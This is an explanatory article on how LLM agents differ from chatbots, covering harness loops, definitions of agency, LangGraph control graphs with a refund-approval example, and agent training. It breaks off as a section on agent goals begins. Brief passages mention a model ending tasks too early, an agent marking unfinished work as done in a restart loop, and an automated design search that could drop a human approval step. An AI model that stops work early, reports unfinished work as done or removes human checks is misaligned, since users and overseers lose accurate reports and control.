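# LLM Agents and Chatbots: Goals, Planning, Environment Feedback and Stop Conditions

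## How does an LLM agent differ from a chatbot?

A chatbot uses a language model to reply to a person's message, then waits for the next one. An LLM agent puts the same kind of model in a loop with tools. The model can output a request to open a file, run a command or query a database. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, whose next output helps determine whether the loop continues and, if so, what happens. The question-answering products of 2023 were mostly chatbots. Codex from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic, which write and repair software on a user's computer, are LLM agents. Most of the difference lies in a few lines of ordinary code around the model, so it is easy to demonstrate, but the exact boundary between chatbots and agents has proved much harder to define.

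### The model and the harness

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It works on tokens, which are integers that stand for words or fragments of words. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains that in a single call to a model, software translates the prompt (all the text prepared for the model) into input tokens, the model generates output tokens one after another, and software translates these back into text. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call.

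The user sees a Codex session as a continuing conversation, but Codex does not rely on anything stored from the previous request. Each new prompt has to contain all the earlier messages and tool call results, so the prompt keeps growing. A long session can fill the context window, and the software then has to shorten the history, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary (context compaction).

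An LLM also outputs only text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), a survey of 22 systems, states that an LLM "cannot act". Instead, it can produce a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and its arguments, for instance the tool `shell` with the command `pytest`. The command is run by the harness, the ordinary program around the model that supplies the context, executes tool calls and runs the loop. Weber points out that the surrounding system also holds the credentials. A model "with access to e-mail" is, strictly, a model whose output goes to a program with that access. GitHub's documentation describes the harness of its command-line agent as "purely mechanical": when the model's output contains tool calls, the program executes them and calls the model again.

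A step is one model call together with the results of the tool calls in its output. A turn is everything from a user's message until control returns to the user, so it may contain one step or several hundred. Developers use these terms differently. Bolin uses "turn" in this sense, but Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's loop and many research papers use it for a single step. A limit of "200 turns" in a benchmark usually means 200 steps.

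### Two loops and one failing test

Both kinds of system call the model in the same way. They differ in what brings about the next call. In a chat loop, the user does:

```
history = [instructions]
repeat:
    message = wait_for_user()
    if the user has left: stop
    history.append(message)
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    show(reply)
```

In an agent loop, the model's own output does:

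```
history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, wait_for_user()]
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    history.append(output)
    if output has no tool calls:
        show(output)
        stop
    for call in output.tool_calls:
        history.append(run(call))
```

The function `model(history)` could be the same model in both loops. The loops differ in where `wait_for_user()` sits. In a chatbot, it is inside the loop, so the loop cannot repeat without a person. In an agent, it is outside the loop, and a test for tool calls determines whether the loop repeats. Deployed agents nest the agent loop inside a chat loop. When the inner loop of Codex stops, for example, the user reads the closing message and may write another, which starts a new turn. Most harnesses can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum number of steps, that end the loop regardless of what the model writes.

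Suppose a programmer has a small Python library with twelve tests, and one fails because the function `parse_date` reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April.

With a chatbot, the programmer copies the function and the error message into the chat window. The model replies that the code reads the month first, and it suggests a day-first format. The programmer edits the file and runs the tests. The date test now passes, but a test of the module `orders.py` fails because that module passes American dates such as "12/25/2025" to the same function. The programmer pastes in the new error, and the model suggests adding a `month_first` option and turning it on in `orders.py`. The programmer makes both changes, runs the tests again, sees twelve passes and closes the window. The model wrote two replies, while the programmer chose what to show it, made the edits, ran the tests three times and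 decided when the job was done.

With an agent, the programmer types "Fix the failing date test" and the following happens.

| Step | The model's output | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: run the tests | 11 pass; `test_day_first` expected 3 April 2026 and got 4 March 2026 |
| 2 | Tool call: read `dates.py` | The text of the file, in which `parse_date` reads the month first |
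| 3 | Tool calls: change the format to day first; run the tests | `test_day_first` passes; `test_us_orders` now fails on "12/25/2025", with the line of `orders.py` that calls `parse_date` |
| 4 | Tool calls: add the option `month_first`; switch it on in `orders.py`; run the tests | All 12 pass |
| 5 | Text only: a short account of the repair, ending "all 12 tests pass" | Nothing, since there is no tool call, and the loop ends |

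These five steps make up one turn. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar request, to fix a login module's tests, that takes four passes. The model calls tools to run the tests in the first pass, read two files in the second, and edit and test again in the third. In the fourth, it reports success. A question about which files are present might take two or three passes, and reorganising a module can take dozens of tool calls.

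The model makes the same mistake in both versions of the story, but the error message reaches it differently. The programmer relays it by hand in the chat, while in the agent loop it arrives as environment feedback, which is information from outside the model about the result of an action. The product also differs. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's main output is often the changed code on the user's machine, and that the closing message mainly signals that the loop has ended. The harness treats the lack of a tool call in step 5 as the end of the task, and would do so even if two tests were still failing.

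### What counts as an agent

People disagreed about what "agent" means before large language models existed. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in use and found several far too broad. One textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that this makes every program an agent if input counts as perceiving and output as acting.

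Franklin and Graesser's own proposal makes feedback central. An agent belongs to an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because the payslips it prints do not normally alter its next input, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until someone calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. They anticipated this result and accepted it, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". A plain chatbot comes closer to qualifying than the payroll program, since its replies affect what the user writes next. But Franklin and Graesser also held that an agent should not need another entity to feed it input, and a chatbot depends on a person for its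 input.

Developers today use narrower definitions that focus on control. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the path that models and tools follow, while in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The post later describes agents more modestly as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The pseudocode above would be enough to satisfy this description.

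The programmer Simon Willison had avoided the word "agent" for years and had collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. In September 2025, he settled on a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The phrase "to achieve a goal" implies that the loop must have a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because one model may give a goal to another. He also saw no need to require memory, since the record of earlier tool calls already provides short-term memory.

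Anthropic's and Willison's definitions would cover nearly the same systems, but they make different things explicit. Willison's sentence alone does not specify what drives the loop, so it might include a script that contains one model call and repeatedly calls a tool until some condition holds. In his commentary, the model requests the actions, which rules out such a script. Anthropic's sentence specifies who is in control but mentions neither a goal nor an end. Later in the post, Anthropic writes that a task often ends on completion and that developers commonly set a maximum number of iterations. A thermostat, by contrast, has feedback and something like a goal but never finishes, so the question of whether it has stopped too early does not arise.

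Other definitions are much looser. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote Anthropic's definition alongside OpenAI's, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI's wording describes what the customer gets but not how the system works. Weber's definition is broader still. For the purposes of the survey, Weber counts any prompt-and-response component as an agent, with or without tools, so every chatbot qualifies. A company's announcement that it runs forty agents is therefore not very informative unless readers know which definition it used. The vagueness can also put users off. Lassiter and Bent report an experiment by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent might do on its own.

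### Four borderline cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search when a certain bridge opened. The model outputs a search request, the harness runs the search, and the model answers from the results. Mechanically, this is the agent loop run for two steps, the second without a tool call. Whether the system is an agent depends on what the code would have allowed, which a single run cannot show. If the harness permits exactly one search and then forces an answer, the model's output never determines whether the loop continues, and the system is closer to a workflow. If the model could have searched again after a poor result, the system fits Willison's definition of an agent, and the run was short only because the question was easy.

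*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, uses a stricter definition of an agent. Its working test requires at least three tool calls without human help, the ability to choose among tools, and write access to a computer. It treats web search in ChatGPT and Claude separately, as mostly retrieval and summary. Write access matters because a search changes only what the model reads next, whereas an edit can break something, as it did in step 3.

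A reasoning model is harder to classify. It writes out long intermediate working before it answers, and on a difficult problem it may go on for ten minutes without calling a tool. Generating text is a kind of loop, since each token becomes part of the input for the next and the model's own output determines when the text ends. But the model gets no feedback from outside during this loop. It may notice a mistake in its own working, but no error message will reveal one. Franklin and Graesser would exclude it because it neither senses nor acts on anything, and Anthropic's and Willison's descriptions both require tools. OpenAI's phrase would probably include it. If the model in the failing-test example had reasoned for ten minutes about `dates.py` alone, it might have guessed that another module relied on month-first dates, but it could not have checked.

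Running on a timer doesn't make a program an agent. Suppose that at two o'clock every night a timer sends the day's server log to a model, and a program e-mails the summary to the staff. This can feel more like an agent than a chatbot does, because nobody starts it or watches it. Franklin and Graesser considered almost the same case when they asked of their payroll program, "What if it called itself on a certain day of the month?" Their two tests still exclude the nightly summary, because each run ends after one output and last night's summary has no effect on tonight's log. The timer replaces the user's first message and doesn't affect what happens afterwards. If it instead started the agent loop, with an instruction to repair whatever tests had failed that day, the result would be an agent by every definition above, because of the loop rather than the timer.

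Everyday and technical uses of the word "agent" differ most clearly for a fixed pipeline. One model call extracts the complaint from a customer's letter, another translates it, a third drafts an answer, and a program posts the answer. No person intervenes between the calls, and the pipeline affects the world directly. Anthropic calls this prompt chaining and classes it as a workflow, because a developer fixed the order and the end in advance. Adding a check between two calls doesn't change this, since the developer wrote the check too. Weber reports a criterion from the literature on systems with several models: whether a model's output or the code determines how many model calls a task takes. The pipeline makes three calls for every letter, whatever it says. The repair of `parse_date`, by contrast, took five steps because the edit in step 3 broke another test, and would have taken four with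 a better first edit.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the feedback loop as what separates an agent from a workflow or a single prompt. It notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too. The language model brings generality to a feedback loop that is much older.

### Agency by degrees

The reasoning model has no contact with the world, while the pipeline acts on the world but lacks discretion. A yes-or-no definition of agency has to combine these properties. Instead of using one, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) names four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially when they occur together.

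Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. A system told to "fix the failing date test" has to find the file and the method itself, whereas "replace `%m/%d/%Y` with `%d/%m/%Y` in `dates.py`" specifies both. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. It is low in the chat version of the example, where the programmer typed in every change, and high in the agent version. Goal-directedness, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is the degree to which the system behaves as if it were designed or trained for a particular measurable objective, such as a count of passing tests. Long-term planning is the degree to which the system's decisions depend on one another over time, as the edit in step 4 depends on the failure in step 3.

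They use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system would take the topic and return the review. The user would no longer need to choose the relevant papers, but would also lose control over that choice. They also distinguish agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. A factory robot may work for weeks without an operator, but it repeats the same motions and affects only the product in front of it, so they consider it autonomous but not agentic. The nightly summary is a similar case.

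A developer can often change one of these properties without changing the others. Claude Code has permission modes that range from asking the user for approval to acting without asking. Requiring approval for every edit makes the failing-test agent's impact less direct, but the model is the same, the request is just as underspecified, and step 4 still depends on step 3.

Weber's survey gives a rough idea of where commercial products fall. In the table below, a copilot is an assistant built into an application such as Excel. The assistant works out what the user wants and passes the request to a specialised component.

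| Form | Model calls per task | Where the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | One | After each answer |
| Copilot | Two | After the result of each action |
| Workflow | Fixed by the process | At optional checkpoints |
| Coding agent | Open, with no upper bound | At the final result only |

Weber classified the systems working alone and largely from vendors' descriptions, so the entries are approximate. The last entry is too strong for Claude Code, whose users can ask to approve each action. Still, systems that make more calls tend to give the user fewer chances to intervene, and a product can move along this scale while keeping its name. For example, GitHub Copilot started as an assistant whose suggestions a developer was supposed to review before running them, and it later added an agent mode.

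Anyone compiling a list of agents still needs a cut-off. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30, twelve of them chat applications with agentic tools. A threshold of two or five tool calls would have been just as defensible as three. Scholars also disagree about which dimensions to count. Lassiter and Bent use five, including "learning and adaptation", which is not in Chan and colleagues' list and which Franklin and Graesser treated as optional. The failing-test agent would get a mixed rating on this dimension. It changed course when `test_us_orders` failed, but the run did not change the model's weights, so it may break `orders.py` again next week.

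Chan and colleagues used the word "agency" to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do, since a developer who specifies a task but not the method cannot know the method in advance. They also insisted that this does not shift responsibility from people to machines.

### One model in either role, and what training adds

Because the loop is part of the harness, the same model can be a chatbot in one window and an agent in another. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude without tools "can only respond with text". Franklin and Graesser argued that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which is no longer an agent in a room without light. A model without tools is in much the same position.

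*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that suitable software could in theory turn any LLM into an agent, but that this does not guarantee competence. Results collected in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) support this. They include four models, none of them current, that ran in the same very simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Gemini 3 Pro resolved 74.2% of the issues, OpenAI's o3 58.4%, gpt-oss-120b 26.0% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 9.0%. Because the harness was the same, the gap must come from the models. The results don't show how much of the gap comes from training for tool use, since the models also differ in size, age and general ability.

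Before-and-after comparisons get closer to that. *SWE-Universe* (2026) trained an existing model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on software tasks in a tool loop of up to 200 steps, with a reward that depended on whether an automatic check of the repair passed. The model's score on SWE-Bench Multilingual rose from about 32% to 42.0%, with no change to its size or basic design. The higher figure is the peak of the training curve, so the typical gain was probably a little smaller.

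The training material for agents consists mostly of trajectories, which are complete records of runs, including tool calls and their results. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a collection of about 430,000 trajectories, most of them generated by another model, covering software engineering, terminal use, search, office work and conversations that involve tool use. A model first learns to imitate these records. Then, in reinforcement learning, it acts on its own and receives a reward based on the outcome.

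Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, show how much machinery this takes. Their set-up has an environment with databases and files, a task, a harness and an evaluator, a program that checks the outcome. They split long tasks into small ones that the evaluator can check separately. A run τ with K checkpoints gets the score

R(τ) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K,

where each r is 1 if all the conditions at that checkpoint hold and 0 if they do not. For reinforcement learning they restore the same saved state several times, let the model attempt the next small task from there, and compare the attempts. Those that completed the task count as better than the rest, so the credit goes to a particular stretch of work and is not smeared over the whole run.

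Training an agent is vulnerable to defects in the evaluator, the tools and the tasks. If a tool is faulty or a check is wrong, training penalizes the model for behaving correctly. Mao and colleagues therefore used the records of failed runs to find and repair these defects. With the same tasks and the same number of runs, three rounds of repair cut the rate of tool-call errors in the selected training records by 45.5%, and scores on three benchmarks rose by 3.65 to 5.25 percentage points. So some tool-use errors that seem to be the model's fault may come from its training environment.

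A model can also become a better agent through training outside the agent loop. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained inside a coding harness, on runs of up to 200 steps, and also on software repairs without an agent harness. It reports that the training without a harness improved the model's performance as an agent too.

Training for tool use adds habits to such knowledge, and some of them involve not calling a tool. One benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe counts a response as correct if the model calls the right tools with the right arguments, or if it calls none when none is needed. The model probably also learns when to stop from this training. In the multi-turn runs of Mao and colleagues, a reply without tool calls ends the turn, as in step 5 of the failing-test example, and the evaluator then checks the state the model has left. A model that writes its closing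 message too soon gets no reward for that task, so the reward depends on when the model stops as well as on how it works.

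## How is the control flow of a deployed agent built?

Training affects what a model writes, but the harness determines what can happen next. In the simplest agent loop, either the harness runs the requested tools or the turn ends. Developers often want more structure. For example, a shop may want its agent to look up every order before offering a refund, and may want a member of staff to approve large refunds. Developers can specify this structure in a control graph, whose nodes are the steps a system can take and whose edges show which steps may follow which. They disagree about how much of an agent's path the graph should fix in advance.

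### Nodes, edges and shared state

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, is a popular tool for writing control graphs. *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph* (Runkle and Chase, 2026) reports more than 65 million downloads a month. According to LangChain's current reference page, *Graph API*, a graph has three parts. The state is a record that all the nodes share, and it might hold the messages so far and the details of an order. A node is an ordinary function that reads the state, does some work, such as a model call, a database query or plain arithmetic, and returns changes to the state. An edge specifies which node runs next.

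A fixed edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the state and returns the name of the next node. START and END mark where a run begins and where a path finishes. Edges can lead back to earlier nodes, forming cycles.

When one node runs at a time, a single move through the graph works as follows. Let s be the state, fₙ the function at node n, and rₙ the routing function that runs after it. Then

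s′ = merge(s, fₙ(s)), and the next node is rₙ(s′).

Each field of the state has its own merge rule. By default, a new value replaces the old one, but a list of messages usually has a rule that appends new ones. For a fixed edge, rₙ returns the same name whatever s′ contains. For a conditional edge, control over the path depends on who or what wrote the field that rₙ reads. If a database filled it in, the data and the code determine the path. If the model wrote it, the model's output determines the path, but only among the names that rₙ can return.

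Nodes can also run in parallel. LangGraph works in rounds called super-steps, and all nodes active in a round run together. The run ends when no node is active and no message is in transit, or when it exceeds a cap on super-steps, which is 10,007 by default. A control graph doesn't have to contain a language model. An example in LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* has one node that tests whether a number is even and another that writes a sentence with the answer.

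### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent for refund requests. The shop's policy requires a look at the order first, and a person's approval once the refunds on an order exceed $100. In LangGraph, the developer could declare the graph like this:

```python
def after_classify(state):
    return "look_up" if state["kind"] == "refund" else END

def after_choose(state):
    calls = state["messages"][-1].tool_calls
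    if not calls:
        return END
    return "approve" if over_limit(state, calls) else "act"

def after_approve(state):
    return "act" if state["approved"] else END

g = StateGraph(RefundState)
for node in (classify, look_up, choose, approve, act):
    g.add_node(node.__name__, node)

g.add_edge(START, "classify")
g.add_conditional_edges("classify", after_classify, ["look_up", END])
g.add_edge("look_up", "choose")
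g.add_conditional_edges("choose", after_choose, ["approve", "act", END])
g.add_conditional_edges("approve", after_approve, ["act", END])
g.add_edge("act", "choose")

refund_agent = g.compile(checkpointer=saver)
```

Calling `compile` checks the structure, for example for nodes that aren't connected to the rest. The developer then starts a run by calling `invoke` with a customer's message.

A customer writes that a $180 kettle arrived broken. In `classify`, a model call labels the message "refund". In `look_up`, ordinary code fetches the order. In `choose`, the model receives the message, the order and descriptions of three tools, which pay a refund, send a replacement or e-mail the customer. The model outputs a call for a $180 refund. This is over the limit, so the run goes to `approve` and pauses until a staff member approves the refund. `act` then makes the payment, and the run follows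 the edge back to `choose`, where the model receives the result. The model writes a closing message without a tool call, and the run ends after six super-steps and three model calls.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Is this a refund request? | The model, in `classify` |
| Should the agent see the order first? | Code, through a fixed edge |
| Refund, replacement or e-mail? | The model, in `choose` |
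| Does the sum need approval? | Code, in `over_limit` |
| Should the shop pay a large sum? | A person |
| Is there anything left to do? | The model, unless the person refuses |

The model can't skip the approval, because the only path from a large refund to `act` is through `approve`. But the rule depends on how the function `over_limit` calculates the total. If it checked each refund separately, two refunds of $90 would go through without approval, so it has to add the new refund to those the shop has already paid on the order.

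The classification is a weaker point. If the model mislabels the customer's message as a general complaint, the run ends and no later node can correct the mistake. A model that chose its own path might have looked up the order anyway and identified what the customer wanted, but the developer ruled out that recovery when excluding unwanted paths.

LangChain's *Thinking in LangGraph* works through a similar system for customer e-mails, with human review for urgent, billing and complex cases. It also explains that LangGraph saves the state between super-steps and, when the reviewer answers, runs the interrupted node again from its first line. If the refund agent's developer had put the payment before the request for approval in the same node, the customer would be paid twice. Node boundaries therefore determine which work the system repeats after a pause or a failure, as well as the order in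 which steps can run.

### Five workflow patterns

Anthropic describes five common arrangements of model calls as workflows, and each one is a small control graph. Prompt chaining, which the complaint-letter pipeline uses, is a row of nodes joined by fixed edges, sometimes with a check between them. Routing has one conditional edge near the start, like the one after `classify`. Anthropic's examples include sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model.

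In parallelization, several edges leave one node, and code combines the results. The branches may do different parts of a job. For instance, one model call can answer the customer while another screens the message for abuse, which Anthropic says tends to work better than asking one call to do both. The branches may also all do the same job, as when several prompts check the same code for security holes, and code then takes a vote of their answers.

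In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model divides the task and so determines how many workers there are. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* gives the example of updating installation instructions for several software libraries across an unknown number of documents. The developer can't draw the edges to the workers beforehand, so LangGraph's `Send` function creates one copy of a worker node for each item when the run reaches that point.

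In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the first revises it in response, repeating until the evaluator accepts the result. Anthropic recommends this pattern when the criteria are clear and feedback visibly improves the draft, as in literary translation.

The last two patterns don't fit neatly into the definition of a workflow, because the model's output determines how many model calls a task takes. Weber reported this as the criterion for telling agents from fixed pipelines. The developer still decides what kinds of call are possible and which can follow which. Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is clearest for the first three patterns, and a product team that uses the other two has already given the model some control. These two may also be common. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* names sequential,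 parallel and evaluator-optimizer arrangements as the three that cover most production uses, although this is based on its experience with dozens of teams and not on a count.

### The graph with two nodes

Take `classify`, `look_up` and `approve` out of the refund agent, and what remains is one node that calls the model and one that runs tools:

```python
def after_model(state):
    return "tools" if state["messages"][-1].tool_calls else END

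g.add_edge(START, "model")
g.add_conditional_edges("model", after_model, ["tools", END])
g.add_edge("tools", "model")
```

This is the usual agent loop in graph form. LangChain's *Quickstart* builds this graph for a calculator with three tools and asks it to add 3 and 4. The run goes from the model to the tools and back to the model. The repair of `parse_date` would fit the same graph and take nine super-steps, five in the model node and four in the tool node.

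The only conditional edge depends on the model's output, so that output determines every choice of path. The developer influences the agent through the prompt, the choice of tools and the tools' code. The library in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* runs the same loop without requiring the developer to declare a graph. So the disagreement about graphs is mostly about how much to build around these two nodes.

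### Loops around loops

A node can contain a whole agent with its own loop. Suppose the refund agent has a tool called `check_fraud` that starts a second agent, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent might spend twelve steps reading the customer's purchase history and then write one paragraph. Only the paragraph enters the first agent's history, which keeps that agent's prompt short. But this also prevents the first agent from seeing a mistake in step 7 unless the sub-agent mentions it in the paragraph.

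OpenAI calls this the manager pattern and contrasts it with a handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. In its example, a triage agent receives a question about a delivery and hands the customer over to an agent for orders. A manager regains control when the inner loop ends, but after a handoff, the first agent regains it only if the developer has provided a handoff back. OpenAI advises developers to get all they can from a single agent first, and to split it when the prompt fills up with conditions or when the model keeps choosing the wrong tool. Overlap between tools causes more trouble than their number. Some of its customers' agents manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones.

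The model can also write the outer loop. In 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code. According to the product's documentation, for a job such as changing 500 files, the model writes a script that starts many sub-agents, and a separate program runs it. The script sets the order of work, and a person can read it and run it again. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that such a script can use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session.

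The "Ralph loop" is much cruder. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. It restarts an agent on the same objective again and again:

```
repeat:
    run_agent(contents of PROMPT.md)
```

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes the outer loop's main feature as a fresh context on every pass, with anything worth keeping stored in files. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to open a to-do list, translate the next unfinished file into another programming language, run the tests and tick the file off. After forty passes, forty files may be done, and the agent has never had to read the history of an earlier pass. The context window never fills up, so the harness has nothing to summarise. But the to-do list is now the agent's only memory. If the agent ticks off a file it has not finished, every later pass skips that file.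 In this bare form, the outer loop also has no stop condition, so it keeps running after the list is complete.

By mid-2026, programmers were exchanging more careful versions, with a trigger, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory. Macedo argues that such a loop makes sense only when the result of one pass changes what the next pass does. Otherwise it's a scheduled task, like the nightly summary of a server log. Macedo also classified fifty loops from a public collection by hand. In 70% of them, the main check was a test or fixed rule that a program could apply immediately. Another 22% relied mainly on a model's judgement, and one loop relied on a person's. The figures cover only loops that people chose to publish, and they don't show how many work, because Macedo didn't run them.

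### The dispute over detailed graphs

In its guide, OpenAI argues against frameworks that require developers to define every branch, loop and condition in advance as a graph. It says the graph is clear to look at but becomes cumbersome as the work gets more varied, and developers often have to learn a special language for it. OpenAI instead recommends its own Agents SDK, a library in which developers use ordinary code.

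LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, took this as an attack on LangGraph. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) replied that OpenAI had mixed up two questions: whether a developer writes the graph in advance or leaves it implicit in a library, and how much freedom the graph gives the model. Chase is right that these are separate questions, because a developer declares the two-node graph completely in advance and it still allows any sequence of tool calls. Both companies had a product to promote, but they agreed on more than their tone suggested. OpenAI's guide also says that a fixed solution may be enough, and Chase accepts that some tasks need only the simple loop.

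The main disagreement is about the second question, and the argument for detailed graphs starts with predictability. Chase holds that a system becomes less predictable as the model gets more control, and that some businesses need predictability to keep their customers' trust or satisfy a regulator. Chase also notes that predictability is different from reliability. For example, a refund agent that rejected every request would be perfectly predictable but not reliable.

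Auditing is a better argument for using a graph. An inspector can read the refund graph and confirm that every large refund goes through `approve`, without running the system. If the same rule were only in the prompt, the inspector would have to test how often the model follows it. A drawing also helps people who don't write code. The finance company Ramp praised OpenAI's visual graph editor for keeping its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page".

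However, this argument doesn't show that a detailed graph is needed. The developer could keep the two-node graph and put the approval rule inside the refund tool, so that the tool can't pay more than $100 until a person has agreed. The guarantee would be just as strong, and the model could do everything else in any order. OpenAI's guide suggests a similar approach, in which developers rate each tool's risk based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and high ratings trigger a check. Graphs have a clearer advantage for rules about the sequence of actions, such as "look up the order before you speak to the customer", which are harder to enforce inside a tool than rules about a single action.

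Graphs can also save money. In an agent loop, each model call reads the whole history. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Then n calls read

2,000n + 500n(n − 1)

tokens in total, which is 20,000 for five calls and 230,000 for twenty. If twenty nodes each received only the instructions and the previous result, they would read about 60,000. Model providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, so the real difference in price is smaller. A graph also lets the developer use a cheap model for easy nodes such as `classify`.

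All of this assumes that the developer can foresee the steps. In the `parse_date` example, nobody knew that `orders.py` relied on American dates until a test failed. A developer could add a branch for that case, but the next repair would need a different one. Runkle and Chase concede that the steps of open-ended research can't be fixed in advance. LangChain first built its research agent on fixed graphs and later moved to a freer loop, and GPT Researcher, a popular open-source alternative, made the same change. Their concession is good evidence because it counts against the product they recommend. They still favour graphs where the structure is known, as in a search assistant that always classifies a question, searches three company sources and combines the results.

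Better models can also make a structure obsolete. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic's engineers added code to their harness to clear the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the code was no longer needed. A node added to work around a model's weakness therefore needs regular review. The approval node in the refund agent is different, because the shop wants a person to be responsible for large payments however good the model becomes.

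Six months after Chase's reply, OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual editor in which users drag and connect nodes. Chase predicted in *Not Another Workflow Builder* that such editors would lose simple jobs to agents with a prompt and some tools, and complicated ones to graphs in code, because large visual graphs are hard to follow. In June 2026, OpenAI added a notice to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) that Agent Builder would close on 30 November 2026. It directed users to the Agents SDK for code and to a ChatGPT product for instructions in plain language, the two alternatives Chase had named. OpenAI gave no reason, and the closure is little evidence for or against graphs in code.

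That same month, several popular videos claimed that Anthropic had told developers to stop building agents. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, checked the claim and found no such advice. Anthropic had added a note to its 2024 post saying that the tools described there have changed. But Anthropic still recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where the model has to make decisions along the way.

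### Searched graphs and trained agents

LangChain and OpenAI argue mainly from experience with customers, and neither has published a measurement of the same task under both designs. Agentless, a 2024 software repair system from the University of Illinois, used a fixed sequence. It found the faulty code, wrote several repairs, then selected one by running tests. It solved 32% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, at about $0.70 each, which was better than any open-source agent at the time. Gemini 3 Pro, working in the simple loop, has since solved 74.2% of a related set, SWE-bench Verified. The problems and the models both differ, so the two figures can't show which design is better for a given model. They do suggest that the fixed sequence's early advantage owed a lot to the weakness of the models then used in the loop.

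A third option is to let a program search for the graph. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, a model writes new agent designs as code. The system tests each design on sample problems and stores the results in an archive, which the model draws on for its next attempt. The best design beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test. AFlow, from the same year, searches more systematically. It treats each graph as a point in a tree of possible changes, picks a promising graph, has a model alter it, and scores the new version on a set of problems.

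AFlow reported an average gain of 5.7% over hand-designed methods on six benchmarks, and of 19.5% over earlier automated search. These figures imply that the earlier automated method, ADAS, did worse than hand-designed ones in these tests, even though it had beaten them in its own. The result of a search evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. The benchmarks were also short problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, with known answers that the search could score easily. The refund agent has no such score. A search that rewarded fast service and customer satisfaction might well remove `approve`, unless the developer ruled that out first.

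Reinforcement learning changes the model rather than the graph, as in the training that *SWE-Universe* describes. Chase's example is OpenAI's Deep Research, which runs a simple loop around a model trained for that task. Chase expected the approach to work where a company can train a model on its own task, or where the large laboratories already train on something very similar, as they do for programming. Few companies could train on their own tasks in 2025, and customer support differs from one company to the next, so the laboratories' training may not match what a given company needs.

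Training can also tie a model to one kind of harness. Chase quotes a developer's complaint that new models had become excellent in a terminal but poor in the code editor Cursor, apparently because their training had favoured the terminal. Since then, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) has advertised a "model-native harness" designed for the company's own models. A developer who adopts it gets a loop close to the one the model was trained with, but may find it harder to switch to another company's model later.

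## Where is an agent's goal kept, and does the agent hold to it?

An agent's goal usually reaches the model as prompt text from several sources, and the control graph doesn't have to state it. Training also adds tendencies that don't appear in any text. These influences can conflict, and some can be lost over a long run, so there may be more than one answer to what the agent's goal is.

### Five places for a goal

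An agent's goal can be kept in five places. The first is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which the harness puts at the start of every prompt. The second is the user's request, which comes after the system prompt. The harness may also store a goal as data, such as a condition for ending the run, and some coding agents have a command that sets one. The agent can write notes to itself, like the to-do list in the Ralph loop. The model's weights hold whatever habits the model learned in training. In the failing-test example, the five places might contain the following.

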